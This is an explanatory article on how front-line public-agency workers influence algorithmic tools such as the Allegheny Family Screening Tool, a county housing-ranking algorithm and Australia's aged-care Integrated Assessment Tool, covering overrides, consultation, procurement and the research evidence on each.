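# Front-line workers' influence over algorithmic tools in public agencies

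## Front-line decisions, algorithmic tools and two kinds of influence

Many public agencies give their front-line workers, the employees who deal with the public or decide individual cases, software that scores, ranks or decides those cases. A call screener at a child-abuse hotline sees a risk score next to the caller's allegation. A benefits officer sees an entitlement that the software has already calculated. Front-line workers' influence over such algorithmic tools is their say in how much a tool's output counts and in whether anyone changes the tool when it goes wrong. These workers are often the first to notice a bad output because they handle the file and sometimes meet the family. The people who can correct it generally work in management, in a data office or at a contractor. The best-documented examples come from child-welfare screening in the United States and from aged-care assessment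 and welfare debt recovery in Australia.

### How discretion moves from the desk to the system

Most research on front-line work starts from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky's 1980 book on street-level bureaucracy. He used the term for public employees, such as welfare workers, police officers and tax inspectors, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what those citizens receive or suffer. Rules never anticipate every situation, so workers have to decide whether an applicant is employable, or whether a student's parents are really unwilling to pay. Time and money are short, so they also have to decide which files to examine closely. Lipsky concluded that public policy is "actually made in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers" (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis, 2002, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*). Chang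 and Brewer (2022) point to the paradox in Lipsky's account that the work depends on these employees' professional judgement, yet dense rules and clients' demands constrain them.

Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, asked how computers affect this arrangement. One of their cases is the Dutch agency for student grants. Before the mid-1960s its officials judged each applicant personally, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. This discretion could be unfair. Officials could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

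The agency then mechanised, and by the early 1980s officers did little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call such an agency a screen-level bureaucracy. A 1986 statute set out the assessment in detail. After that, clerks typed in forms, the computer issued the decision, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. From the mid-1990s applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too. The end result is a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff design systems, manage production or answer questions at a help desk.

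The discretion moved to the people who turned the statute into code, because they had to choose definitions and decide what vague terms would mean. Bovens and Zouridis therefore argue that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts are the new street-level bureaucrats, although they never meet a client. Their example is the rule on students' travel expenses. The designers built one reading of it into the system, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. A designer's misreading affects everyone the rule applies to, rather than one official's caseload.

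*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers settled 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. But it limits this account to large "production agencies", such as tax and social security offices, and makes no claim about social work, policing, schools or courts. The later research it reviews supports the account only partly. Inspectors, for instance, acted strategically to protect their room for judgement, and one study of system-level agencies found that discretion at the operating level was hidden rather than gone.

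The Dutch account does not apply to child welfare, where a worker still decides, with a score to consult. The software there is a decision-support tool, meaning that a person should weigh its output before deciding. The Dutch student grant, by contrast, was an automated decision because the clerk handling the file could not change the outcome. Even when a person decides, the amount of discretion that person has can vary. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) draws on eight months in a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, including attendance at 55 meetings and interviews with 20 people about four algorithms in daily use. It found that algorithms could support caseworkers' judgement where the agency's own procedures fully backed them, but that relying on algorithms to serve the bureaucracy's needs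 could damage that judgement. The rules around a tool therefore need as much attention as the tool itself.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The most studied example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a statistical model that the Department of Human Services (DHS) of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses at its child-welfare hotline. The county sorts reports into two legal classes. It must investigate child protective services referrals, which often overlap with police and medical inquiries. General protective services referrals include reports of a risk of harm (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The county can either "screen in" these referrals for investigation or "screen out" and dismiss them, and the AFST is meant to inform that choice.

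When someone such as a teacher or relative calls the hotline, the call screener records the allegation, checks the names against the county's data warehouse, adds other members of the household and runs the tool, which returns a score from 1 (low risk) to 20 (high risk). The screener then recommends screening the case in or out. A supervisor receives the case report, the recommendation and the score, and either makes the final decision or sends the report back for more information. Neither the investigator who takes over a screened-in case nor any later caseworker sees the score. Intake staff make more than 80 of these decisions a day.

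At the extremes of the score range, the software can also set a default decision, according to an April 2024 research summary by Allegheny County DHS. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the call screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the default is screen-in. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the default is screen-out. A supervisor can override either default. An override is a worker's decision that departs from what a tool recommends or sets.

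A model's prediction target is the outcome that its developers train it to predict. The AFST's developers worked from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, with 800 data fields available, and the first version predicted both re-referral to the hotline and removal from home. Later versions dropped re-referral because a high score could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse or neglect. The score now estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal within two years of the report. However, the county's general web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. Harm and removal differ, because a child can suffer harm that no court hears of, and removal is an action the authorities take. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues,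 2022) reports one call screener's point that only the agency can remove children, so its own involvement is bound to raise the risk that the score expresses.

The tool has also changed, so findings about one version may not hold for the next. Allegheny County DHS's methodology report (2019) dates Version 1 from August 2016 to November 2018. Version 2 followed in December 2018 with a new algorithm, new data sources and revised policies, according to Allegheny County DHS's 2019 overview. The evidence for Version 3 is thinner. The 2024 summary charts its scores for July 2019 to December 2020, which suggests that staff were using it by mid-2019. In October 2026 the county's website still described the AFST as in use.

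### Influence over use and influence over improvement

Front-line staff can influence an algorithmic tool in two separate ways. Influence over use is the power to decide how much the tool's output counts, either in a single case or in the agency's rules. Influence over improvement is the power to have the tool's data, target, thresholds or model changed, or to have the tool withdrawn.

In Allegheny, workers influenced how the tool was improved but gained no more power over individual families' cases. They wanted the score to reflect what the caller was alleging, and in 2018 the model gained a set of allegation categories, such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse" and "Parent/Child Conflict". Their influence was weak, since the county could have refused. The change altered later scores across the hotline, but call screeners still only recommend, and a high-risk default stands until a supervisor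 lifts it.

Supervisors, by contrast, can override the tool's score in an individual case, but doing so doesn't change the model. A call screener described one such case to Kawakami and colleagues. The score seemed high mainly because the data included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff saw no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the score, but another family with an absent father could run into the same problem. Supervisors have to write down a reason for overriding a high-risk default, and the designers meant those notes partly as feedback, but staff were unsure whether anyone used them.

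Allegheny County DHS stresses that screeners and supervisors keep their discretion in all cases. This is a fair description of their influence over how the tool is used, at least on paper, though monitoring of overrides complicates it. It has no bearing on whether a screener who spots a faulty data field can get it fixed.

### The points at which someone can shape a tool

Eight decisions shape a tool, from the decision to buy it to the decision to stop using it. The table shows who usually makes each one. This is a generalisation from Allegheny and the Dutch agencies, and other agencies will differ in the detail.

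| Point of control | What someone decides there | Who usually holds it | In Allegheny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Whether to have a tool, and whose | Agency leaders | DHS sought proposals in 2014 and chose a team led from Auckland University of Technology |
| Prediction target | What the score stands for | Developers and agency leaders | Court-ordered removal within two years |
| Data | Which records feed the model, and what goes into them | Developers choose the fields; front-line workers fill in some of them | Screeners select allegation types and list the people involved |
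| Thresholds | Which scores trigger a default | Agency leaders | 18 to 20, and 1 to 12, with conditions on children's ages |
| Rules of use | Who sees the output, and who must justify what | Agency leaders, sometimes after hearing staff | Investigators do not see the score |
| Single cases | Whether to follow the output this time | Front-line workers and supervisors, unless the decision is automated | Screeners recommend and supervisors decide |
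| Repair | Whether and when to correct a fault | Developers and technical staff | Allegation categories entered the model in 2018 |
| Withdrawal | Whether to stop using the tool | Agency leaders | In use since 2016 |

Front-line staff have firm influence over single cases and some influence over the data, which they exercise quietly through what they enter. One worker told Kawakami and colleagues of not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" when filling in the allegation type, in case the entries pushed the score up unfairly. The county had foreseen this. It publishes a good deal about the model for outsiders, but its administrators deliberately told their own staff little because they feared that workers who understood the inputs would manipulate them to get the score they wanted. The fear was reasonable, but the policy also left the people who use the tool every day poorly placed to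 say what was wrong with it.

The rows also depend on one another, because whoever settles the purchase and the target narrows what anyone can do further down. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) argues this from 22 public documents on three American systems. It contends that in Allegheny, procurement and design had closed off the choices that mattered before any community engagement began. The paper is about residents, but staff who first encounter a tool at its launch face the same difficulty, since they can argue about thresholds and exceptions only after the target has been set.

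### What the Kawakami study did, and how much it can bear

Much of what is known about how AFST staff see their influence comes from a field study by Kawakami and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Over two visits within two weeks, they spent about 37.5 hours at the county's intake office, observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They sat beside workers and asked them to think aloud as they made screening decisions. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 screening decisions in an hour and a half. The interviews with all thirteen workers typically lasted about 47 minutes each. The county gave the team access, and the team did its analysis independently.

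Their central claim is that staff came to feel they had little say in how the agency used the tool or in improving the model. Staff also said they discussed the tool critically with colleagues less often than before.

The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. It comes from thirteen people in one unusually open county. Nobody measured discussion at an earlier date, so the evidence that it declined rests on memory, and Kawakami and colleagues do not say how many of the thirteen reported a decline. One of the nine screeners had been in the job for less than a year and three more for one to three years, so some had only a short past to compare with. The fieldwork took place about five years after the 2016 launch and cannot show how staff feel in 2026.

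Self-reports can also be inaccurate, as an example from the study shows. One call screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation. During the observation, the same screener switched from screen-out to screen-in after seeing a high score and explained, "I have to recommend it," although the score was too low to trigger the mandatory rule. Workers could also misjudge how often they used to argue about the tool.

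Other sources offer some support for what Kawakami and colleagues found. Allegheny County DHS's 2024 summary repeats the finding that screeners felt their feedback was discounted and does not dispute it, although it lists the finding under how call screeners "think" the tool is being used. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, which are better evidence of how staff treat scores than recollection. Those caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range, much as the Allegheny staff said they did, and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. They criticised the algorithm for relying too heavily on a family's history and for lacking context, but Wildeman found no principled resistance to such tools. This supports what Kawakami and colleagues observed about use,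 but the claim that staff had given up on improving the tool still rests mainly on the thirteen interviews.

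## Who takes part in choosing and designing a tool

Agencies usually adopt an algorithmic tool in five steps. Leaders pick a problem that software might solve, the agency engages a vendor or research partner, developers decide what the tool will predict, a few staff try it in a pilot, and then everyone has to use it. Front-line workers tend to become involved at the pilot stage. By then the agency has put money and effort into one idea and may be reluctant to consider another.

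*Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people at three American agencies about how their agencies decide to build, buy or drop a tool. "Studying up" is the anthropologist Laura Nader's term for research on those who hold power. Six of the 16 were directors or managers, six worked in research and development, two led front-line staff and two were front-line workers. The researchers interviewed the people their contacts at each agency put forward, and they suspect that these agencies have thought harder about AI than most. The interviews are good evidence of how leaders reason, but they included too few front-line workers to show much about what staff experience.

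### Choosing a problem and a supplier

Front-line staff are mostly absent when an agency decides what a tool is for, and sometimes the agency has no clear problem for it to solve. In *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), a developer recalls leaders asking for a model that would find fraud where nobody yet suspected any. The request sounded to the developer like a list of places where an algorithm might fit. The model would have produced more referrals than the agency could investigate. A researcher quoted in *Studying Up Public Sector AI* complained that the outcomes agencies choose "tend to be the things the agencies are interested in" rather than what matters to the people they serve.

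A senior enough official can stop a project at this stage. One agency built a risk score for child-maltreatment screening but never used it, because a director asked how it would have affected the director's own family. The director belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent and had once had to deal with child services. The manager of the development team thought the worry was misplaced and believed the model would have rated that family as extremely low risk. When front-line workers had doubts, however, leaders tried to persuade them.

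American governments buy most of their AI from private vendors. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Five of the cities could not develop their own AI. Most of the employees worked in IT or innovation departments, a few handled purchasing and vendors, one worked in human resources, and none was a caseworker or inspector. The researchers sought people whose jobs involved buying or governing technology, so caseworkers may still have been consulted, but the sample shows which jobs carry formal power. Even these officials can miss a tool, because employees can get free or cheap AI that falls below the cost thresholds for the usual purchasing checks.

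Buying a tool also limits what an agency's own leaders can find out about it. An official in *Studying Up Public Sector AI* described a purchased tool that scored road conditions. A city council member noticed that its scores favoured repairs in some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked the vendor to explain, the vendor refused, saying the information was proprietary. Officials doubted that tougher contracts would help much, because a vendor can sell to a less demanding customer instead. They also said that vendors add AI features to older software through routine updates without telling the city. Vendors might likewise refuse to answer questions from a caseworker who joined the purchasing committee.

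Legal concerns can influence whether an agency builds a tool. Attorneys had advised some leaders and developers not to build a decision tool at all, because its output could become evidence in a lawsuit against the agency. One leader avoided attorneys for this reason, complaining that they "only consider the risks and not the benefits". A front-line worker worried that if a tool helped decide when children in care could go home, an attorney might use a favourable score in court against caseworkers who knew that there was still violence or drug use in the house. An agency that consults neither its lawyers nor its caseworkers at the start is unlikely to hear this concern before it builds the tool.

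*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that public employees mostly take up the chatbots ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini on their own rather than through their institutions. A caseworker who does this chooses the tool, which is unusual, but has no say in how the company builds it. Front-line workers use such tools at least as much as other staff, and know less about the rules. The survey's sample came from an online panel and may over-represent people comfortable with digital tools.

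### What leaders believe about staff

Leaders' assumptions about front-line workers do much to keep them out of choosing and designing tools. Several leaders and developers in *Studying Up Public Sector AI* said they had to "convince" front-line staff that AI was valuable. They attributed the resistance to fear of losing jobs and to ideas about all-knowing machines from popular media. One developer said the fear persisted however often the team explained that the tool would only inform decisions. Another hoped to persuade staff by applying the model's accuracy and fairness measures to human decisions, to show workers that their own way of deciding was a kind of algorithm.

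The front-line workers had different concerns. One, who had helped to pilot a tool, was tired of hearing that it only required people to "push a button". The tool depends on data that someone has to enter consistently, and local offices differ in what they record. At another agency, a researcher pointed out the extra work that a new tool would create. The obvious remedy was to fill in the fields automatically, but the development team could not do this because it did not control the data-entry system.

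Promises about job security do not address a worker's objections to extra typing and incomplete records. Many other workers in these agencies may have feared for their jobs, since two people cannot represent a whole workforce. But a leader who has already decided that an objection comes from ignorance will respond with training, which will not fix the data.

### From the target to the roll-out

Workers in the study said they had no chance to influence what a model should predict, or whether staff could use discretion in applying it. Their managers had a little more influence, as a couple of agencies asked front-line leaders to check whether a model's most heavily weighted variables made sense. That check is useful, but it can happen only after the model is built. One worker doubted that managers remember what the job is like when the day consists of "putting out fires".

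Front-line workers do test the tool during the pilot, which should be their chance to find its faults. But one worker said that colleagues were running the tool without really judging its output. The worker suggested that they may not have wanted to insult the developers, may have had no time, or may not have understood what feedback the developers wanted. An agency could therefore be badly wrong to treat silence during a pilot as approval.

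*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a typical pilot. The developers finished the proof of concept for a document-processing system in July 2025, and from that autumn four British planning authorities trained planning officers and administrative staff to use it in their daily work. The system's output is a suggestion, and the officer keeps the final judgement and the legal responsibility. Officers therefore have influence over how the system is used, but their influence over its improvement depends on whether the developers will still change the design after staff have tested it and given feedback.

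At the roll-out every front-line worker is present, and what remains to them is mostly the single case.

### Removal within two years, or safety now

The agency set a target for the AFST that its staff do not share. The score estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years, but call screeners mostly want to know whether the child is safe now.

According to Kawakami and colleagues, the tool's designers knew that screeners concentrate on immediate danger and chose to predict a distant outcome to complement them. Screeners can judge whether an allegation is alarming, but they cannot easily weigh years of administrative records while the next call is waiting. One of the tool's stated aims is to miss fewer of the conditions that may contribute to future maltreatment. Allegheny County DHS adds that before the AFST, its screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases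 for investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Those figures appear to rank cases by the kind of risk the model predicts, so a screener who rejects that measure has little reason to see them as evidence of poor judgment.

Some workers thought predicting long-term risk was wrong for their job, which is to decide whether someone should look into a particular report. One call screener said that the two-year risk had "very little to do with immediate safety". Others accepted in principle that a long-term forecast could add something to their own judgement, but could not see how to combine the two. A supervisor worried that screeners would read a high score as a sign of present danger. The screener who had pointed out that only the agency can remove children also doubted that the tool was finding the right families. The county had described it as a way to find families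 the agency would otherwise miss, but in this screener's experience the high scores went to families the agency already investigated every time someone reported them.

Truancy cases illustrate the disagreement. A supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues about high scores for 15- and 16-year-olds when the only allegation was that they were missing school. If the child is 15 and the score is 19, the high-risk default applies. The county could argue that the records behind the score show a family in serious trouble, even if the caller reported only truancy. The supervisor's answer is that truancy does not put a teenager in danger, and that most of those records have no bearing on whether the child goes to school.

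In 2018 a deputy director of the department attributed the problem to trust, and said that getting screeners to believe in the score was "a process". This explanation does not fit the complaint very well, because a screener could believe that the score was perfectly accurate and still find it irrelevant to the decision. The purpose of call screening is a question of policy, and the county's leaders have a better claim to settle it than the intake staff do. But after settling it, they needed to explain to screeners what to do with a forecast about 2023 when a child might be unsafe in 2021, and about five years after the launch the staff were still unsure.

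All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said the score helped them when they were uncertain or, in one case, pressed for time. The county has since raised the possibility, in its 2024 summary, of showing several scores for different outcomes instead of a single number. This could meet some of the objection, since it would at least make clearer what kind of risk each score describes.

### The allegation types

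Staff got one change to the model itself, the addition of allegation categories in 2018. This mattered because screeners regard the allegation as central, and the score now partly reflects it.

The screener has to choose from a fixed list of categories. "Parent/Child Conflict" covers quarrels that need no investigation as well as some that do, and callers from different cultures may describe the same quarrel differently. The list also doesn't capture the caller's motives. Screeners told Kawakami and colleagues about separated parents who report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute. Each report adds to the family's count of referrals, which raises the score, and a worker who recognises the pattern cannot enter that information into the model. The score can also be too low. In one case the model had no data about a worrying relative who was visiting the child, and staff screened the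 case in because of what the caller had said. One screener wanted to be able to remove particular items from the calculation and see how the score changed.

Workers had asked for this improvement, but some did not know it had been made because the county's policy was to tell staff little about the model. About three years later, several of the thirteen workers were unsure whether allegations affected the score or thought they hardly mattered. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect, then reran an old truancy case with new allegations of substance abuse and neglect and watched the score rise.

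Allegheny County DHS makes a broader claim for staff influence in its 2024 summary, which says that policies on using the AFST have changed over time, "driven by leadership, but also reflecting input from frontline staff". This claim covers rules of use, such as when a default applies, but not the model. The 2018 change makes it more plausible that the county listens to staff. But the summary gives no example of a policy that staff altered, so an outsider cannot tell what staff asked for or how often leaders refused.

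### Three proposals for doing it better

*The Situate AI Guidebook* is the most direct attempt to involve front-line staff from the first step. It contains 132 questions for an agency to discuss before deciding whether to develop or adopt a tool. The questions cover goals and intended use (52), society and law (38), data and modelling (18), and running the tool after launch (24). For one question, participants imagine that the tool improves its target outcome perfectly and consider what new problems this might create elsewhere. If Allegheny's screeners had discussed that question in 2014, the argument over the two-year target might have taken place before the software existed.

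The agency appoints a facilitator, who picks the topics and invites people to a workshop. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the main arguments against it and the agency's answer to each. The agency publishes the report for comment. An early version of the process required everyone to agree before a project could go ahead. Participants called this impractical because their values and goals differed so much, and the designers dropped it. Dropping the requirement probably made the process easier to adopt, but it also removed the only feature that would have let front-line staff block a tool.

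Of the workers who helped design the guidebook, one wanted meetings to be compulsory, because busy people would skip voluntary ones and those who came would not be typical. Two suggested that front-line staff should first meet alone and write down their concerns, since many social workers would find it daunting to speak up in front of their directors. The guidebook's advice on whom to invite is weaker. It gives the data and modelling questions as an example of a session for AI practitioners only, although front-line workers enter much of the data and know which fields their colleagues leave blank.

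Nobody had tried the guidebook on a real proposal when the paper appeared, although the agencies planned pilots. The evidence for it comes from interviews and design sessions held between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people from four agencies and three advocacy groups. Seven of the 32 were front-line decision-makers, including social-work students with field experience. The sessions show that such people can name the questions they want discussed. No one yet knows whether an agency that discusses those questions ends up with better tools or drops more bad ones.

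Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), who work at or close to Stanford's RegLab, a research group on regulation and governance, would put the effort into testing. Their paper, *Evaluation as Due Process*, examines American unemployment insurance and food assistance. Federal rules require merit staff, meaning civil servants, to decide who is eligible for these benefits, but other federal rules tell states to outsource their technology. States are therefore unsure how much of a decision they may hand to software, and many have experimented anyway. During the pandemic, claims at state unemployment agencies ran as high as 33 times the normal level. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by 42%. An agency in that position is unlikely to make time for a series of workshops.

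The paper argues that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, obliges an agency to evaluate such a system and find out whether the machine or the human makes more wrongful refusals. It cites an audit of state chatbots, conducted for the paper, that exposed weaknesses. It also cites the federal tax agency's long-running evaluation of its telephone help lines, which shows that a stretched agency can measure this kind of service. The paper also calls for a new role for merit staff, but neither the audit nor the help line evaluation tests whether staff should help design a tool. Evaluation would catch a model that predicts badly, but somebody first has to decide what counts as a good result. Even if a study found that the AFST was excellent at predicting removal, that finding would not answer the screeners' objection.

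Some British councils have responded to problems with vendors by building their own tools. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar bodies in the summer of 2025, with special educational needs as their main case. One interviewee described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent". A council can send feedback, but has no guarantee that the supplier will act on it in good time. Another said that a very small number of specialist providers add their own AI to their products and then charge for it. The tools that councils built were designed for particular children's needs, and interviewees thought that these usually suited local demands better.

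When a council builds its own software, the person who notices a fault is closer to the person who can fix it. This could give front-line workers more influence, but the interviews covered councils' dealings with suppliers and government, not whether caseworkers had more say where software was built in-house. Few councils could build their own software anyway. Only 2% of local public-sector staff have a background in digital technology or data, compared with 6% across the British public sector. One interviewee said that best practice was for councils "with a certain amount of capacity".

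### Consultation without power

All of these proposals are forms of consultation, in which the agency asks for staff's views but makes the decision itself. Under co-decision, the agency could not go ahead without the agreement of staff or their representatives.

Critics say that this kind of consultation mainly benefits the agency, which can then tell a council or a newspaper that the workforce helped to shape the tool. They usually cite Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks ways of involving people by how much power they gain and counts consultation alone as tokenism. *Studying Up Public Sector AI* recommends that agency leaders learn the ladder to avoid "participation-washing". A community advocate who worked on the guidebook described a loop in which "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created". Lyu and colleagues interviewed a consultant who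 had designed an AI drafting tool and refused to chat with children just to be able to say it had happened. Neither was talking about employees, but caseworkers are in much the same position if the agency first consults them at the pilot.

The argument for consulting front-line workers anyway is that it takes little time and finds mistakes while they are still easy to fix. The guidebook's sessions with agency workers took about 90 minutes each. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system for more than two years before discovering that over 90% of its accusations were false. Ho and colleagues count nearly 40,000 people accused. A workshop with benefits officers might not have prevented this, and it was a developer, not front-line staff, who recognized the flaw in the proposal to look for unsuspected fraud. The problems that front-line workers are known to have recognized were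 more mundane, such as inconsistent records, extra data entry and how an attorney might use a score.

Those mistakes, such as the AFST's allegation categories, are still worth catching, and staff can get them fixed without a veto because leaders do not want to keep them. Consultation is much weaker when leaders and staff want different things. Screeners objected to the two-year target for years, and the county understood the objection and described it publicly, but the target remains. An agency can make consultation more effective by asking staff before it signs a contract and by answering each objection in writing, as the guidebook's report template requires. It can also set up a standing group, such as the working group behind Australia's aged-care assessment tool. When staff and leaders disagree about the tool's purpose, staff will need something that leaders cannot refuse, such as a legal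 duty to consult them or a union that bargains over adoption.

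## Overriding a tool: free, monitored or forbidden

Staff who had no part in choosing a tool may still be able to override it in individual cases, though agencies differ greatly in how far they allow this. Where the output is only advice, a worker can ignore it without giving a reason. An agency that wants more uniform decisions can make the output the default and require workers who disagree to write down a reason or persuade a supervisor. Managers can also count the overrides and discuss the totals with staff. Workers can then still override the tool, but they may do so less freely when someone is counting. An agency or a legislature can also forbid overrides altogether, in which case a person who gets a wrong result has to ask for a review.

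One tool can combine several of these arrangements. In Allegheny County, an AFST score of 13 is advisory, and a supervisor can screen the case out as a matter of routine. A score of 19 can trigger the high-risk default, and the county's analysts track how often supervisors override it.

### Allegheny's written rule and the monthly count

The written rule in Allegheny is fairly permissive, since a supervisor can override even the high-risk default by writing down a reason. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the tool's designers wanted this step to make supervisors stop and think before rejecting a high score. Staff found it tedious and saw little value in it. Agreeing with the score takes no writing, and the researchers suggest that some workers agreed partly to avoid the extra work.

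In interviews, staff described limits on overrides that were stricter than the rule. They had attended, or heard about, monthly meetings at which an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Nobody knew of a maximum rate, but staff felt they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One supervisor believed that "someone's watching to make sure" most of the high-risk cases went to investigation. Some call screeners and supervisors said they sometimes followed the score against their own best judgement.

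In one worker's account, a report contains a minor allegation, but the family's records raise the score into the high-risk range. The screener sees no safety concern and asks whether the case has to go to an investigator. The worker talks it through with the screener, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Even staff who did not feel the pressure used it to explain their colleagues' behaviour. One screener guessed that supervisors who sided with the score were following directives from the administration.

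The evidence for both the meetings and the pressure comes from the same thirteen people. Kawakami and colleagues do not report any target or penalty, or how many workers had followed a score despite thinking it wrong. The county may never have meant to discourage overrides, but if a supervisor screens a family in because they believe it does, the family still gets an investigation that the supervisor thought unnecessary.

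Managers have good reasons to count overrides. If supervisors lift the default in most truancy cases, the default is probably wrong for truancy, and a count would show this. If one supervisor lifts it far more often than the others, a manager may reasonably want to know why. But managers cannot distinguish a bad default from an overconfident supervisor by a monthly total alone, so somebody has to read the written reasons too. If an agency has no target for overrides, it could also tell its staff that.

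Supervisors also felt pressure from caseworkers, who have to investigate every case that intake screens in. Some caseworkers had complained to one supervisor about high-risk cases screened in against the supervisor's own judgement. The supervisor found these complaints "tricky" to answer because caseworkers never see the score. One call screener guessed that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if intake always followed the tool. During the researchers' visit, the same supervisor screened out a case with a score of 13, reasoning that caseworkers should not have to take it on.

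That decision may well have been right, but it complicates the argument for leaving staff alone. Workers use their discretion to manage colleagues' workloads as well as to protect children, and a manager who never looked at the pattern of overrides would not know which they were doing. Interviews cannot show whether overrides improve decisions overall.

### An alternative that staff were "not supposed" to use

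In another American county, the rules let workers bypass a score they distrusted, but the county discouraged them from doing so. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied the county's algorithm for ranking homeless people for housing. They do not name the county, and they call the tool, which had been in use for more than two years, the Housing Allocation Algorithm. The county had enough vacancies for fewer than half of the people who needed housing, which left more than a thousand people a year without a place.

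The worker asks a few questions to check that the applicant is eligible, then presses a button. The software pulls the applicant's records from the county's data warehouse and estimates how likely the person is to have each of the following over the next 12 months if they stay homeless: more than four emergency room visits, at least one mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and at least one jail booking. It combines the estimates into a score from 1 to 10, and the score determines which waiting lists the person can join.

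Workers gave specific reasons for thinking some scores were wrong. One described a person who had gone to the emergency room every week for two years, then stopped and moved into a tent. This person would appear healthier in the records, but the worker thought their health had probably got worse. Other people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. Free clinics and medical outreach teams may keep no records that the county can use, so a person who relies on them can look healthier than they are. In all of these cases, the tool measures contact with public services rather than how much danger someone is in, which is what the worker is trying to judge.

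Officially, the county offers two remedies when a worker believes that a score does not reflect a person's vulnerability. The worker can run an alternative assessment, a questionnaire that produces its own score from 1 to 10. If that score also looks wrong, the worker can file a request for priority, which happens rarely. But one worker told the researchers that "we're really not supposed to" run the alternative. The same worker had filed a priority request for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only three. The request took a lot of effort, and a client whose worker had less time or persistence might have stayed at three. When the worker had to tell someone that their score qualified them for nothing, the worker felt that both of them were helpless.

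Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people. Only four were county workers, who had been in their unit for between one and a half and three years. The other 17 were staff of non-profit services and people who were or had been homeless. Four workers are enough to show that practice could differ from the written remedy, but not how often workers held back from using it.

The county had reasons to steer staff away from the questionnaire. It had adopted the algorithm partly to stop using an earlier version of the questionnaire, which was slow and asked distressing questions, including whether the applicant had exchanged sex for money. Officials also suspected that people's answers were inaccurate. One formerly homeless participant agreed that the questionnaire was easy to game and credited their own success to being "a really good test taker". Scarcity also matters, because moving one person up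 the list pushes somebody else down, and the worker who asks for the change has met only the person moving up.

Staff had also lost some influence over how the county's tools were improved. A service provider recalled that the county used to discuss at least once a year whether to add questions to the old questionnaire. Those discussions stopped after a few sessions to introduce the algorithm. Workers did not know how the new tool weighed its data, and its developers had told their supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". A worker who cannot see why the software gave someone a three will find it harder to argue that the score should be an eight.

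### What Australian assessors enter, and what the algorithm decides

Australian law forbids staff to override the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a stricter rule than in either American example. The tool determines how much government-funded help an older person can get under Support at Home, a programme that provides care in people's own homes. The programme began on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act.

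An assessor visits or telephones the older person and asks about their health, mobility and circumstances. The assessment can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs. Officials from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (DoHDA) gave evidence that about 24% of assessments are done by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor enters the answers in the IAT and runs the algorithm, which produces a funding classification. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based, meaning it applies fixed rules to the answers. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority category. The assessor then writes a support plan that fits the funding.

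An "assessment delegate" reviews the completed assessment and makes the formal decision, but may not change the classification. Senator David Pocock, an independent, asked the officials what the point of the delegate was, then. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, called the delegate a "check and balance" who makes sure that assessors have filled in the tool as they were trained to. On this account, the delegate decides that the answers accurately represent the person, and the classification follows from those answers. The decision is still automated, like the Dutch student grant, even though a person signs it.

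Assessors can also write notes in free-text fields, which the algorithm ignores. Atkinson said that including them was "not practical", but that they were still useful for writing the support plan. The department kept the fields after assessors in a trial said they valued them. A note that a daughter who does all the lifting is about to move away could therefore improve the advice in the plan without increasing its funding.

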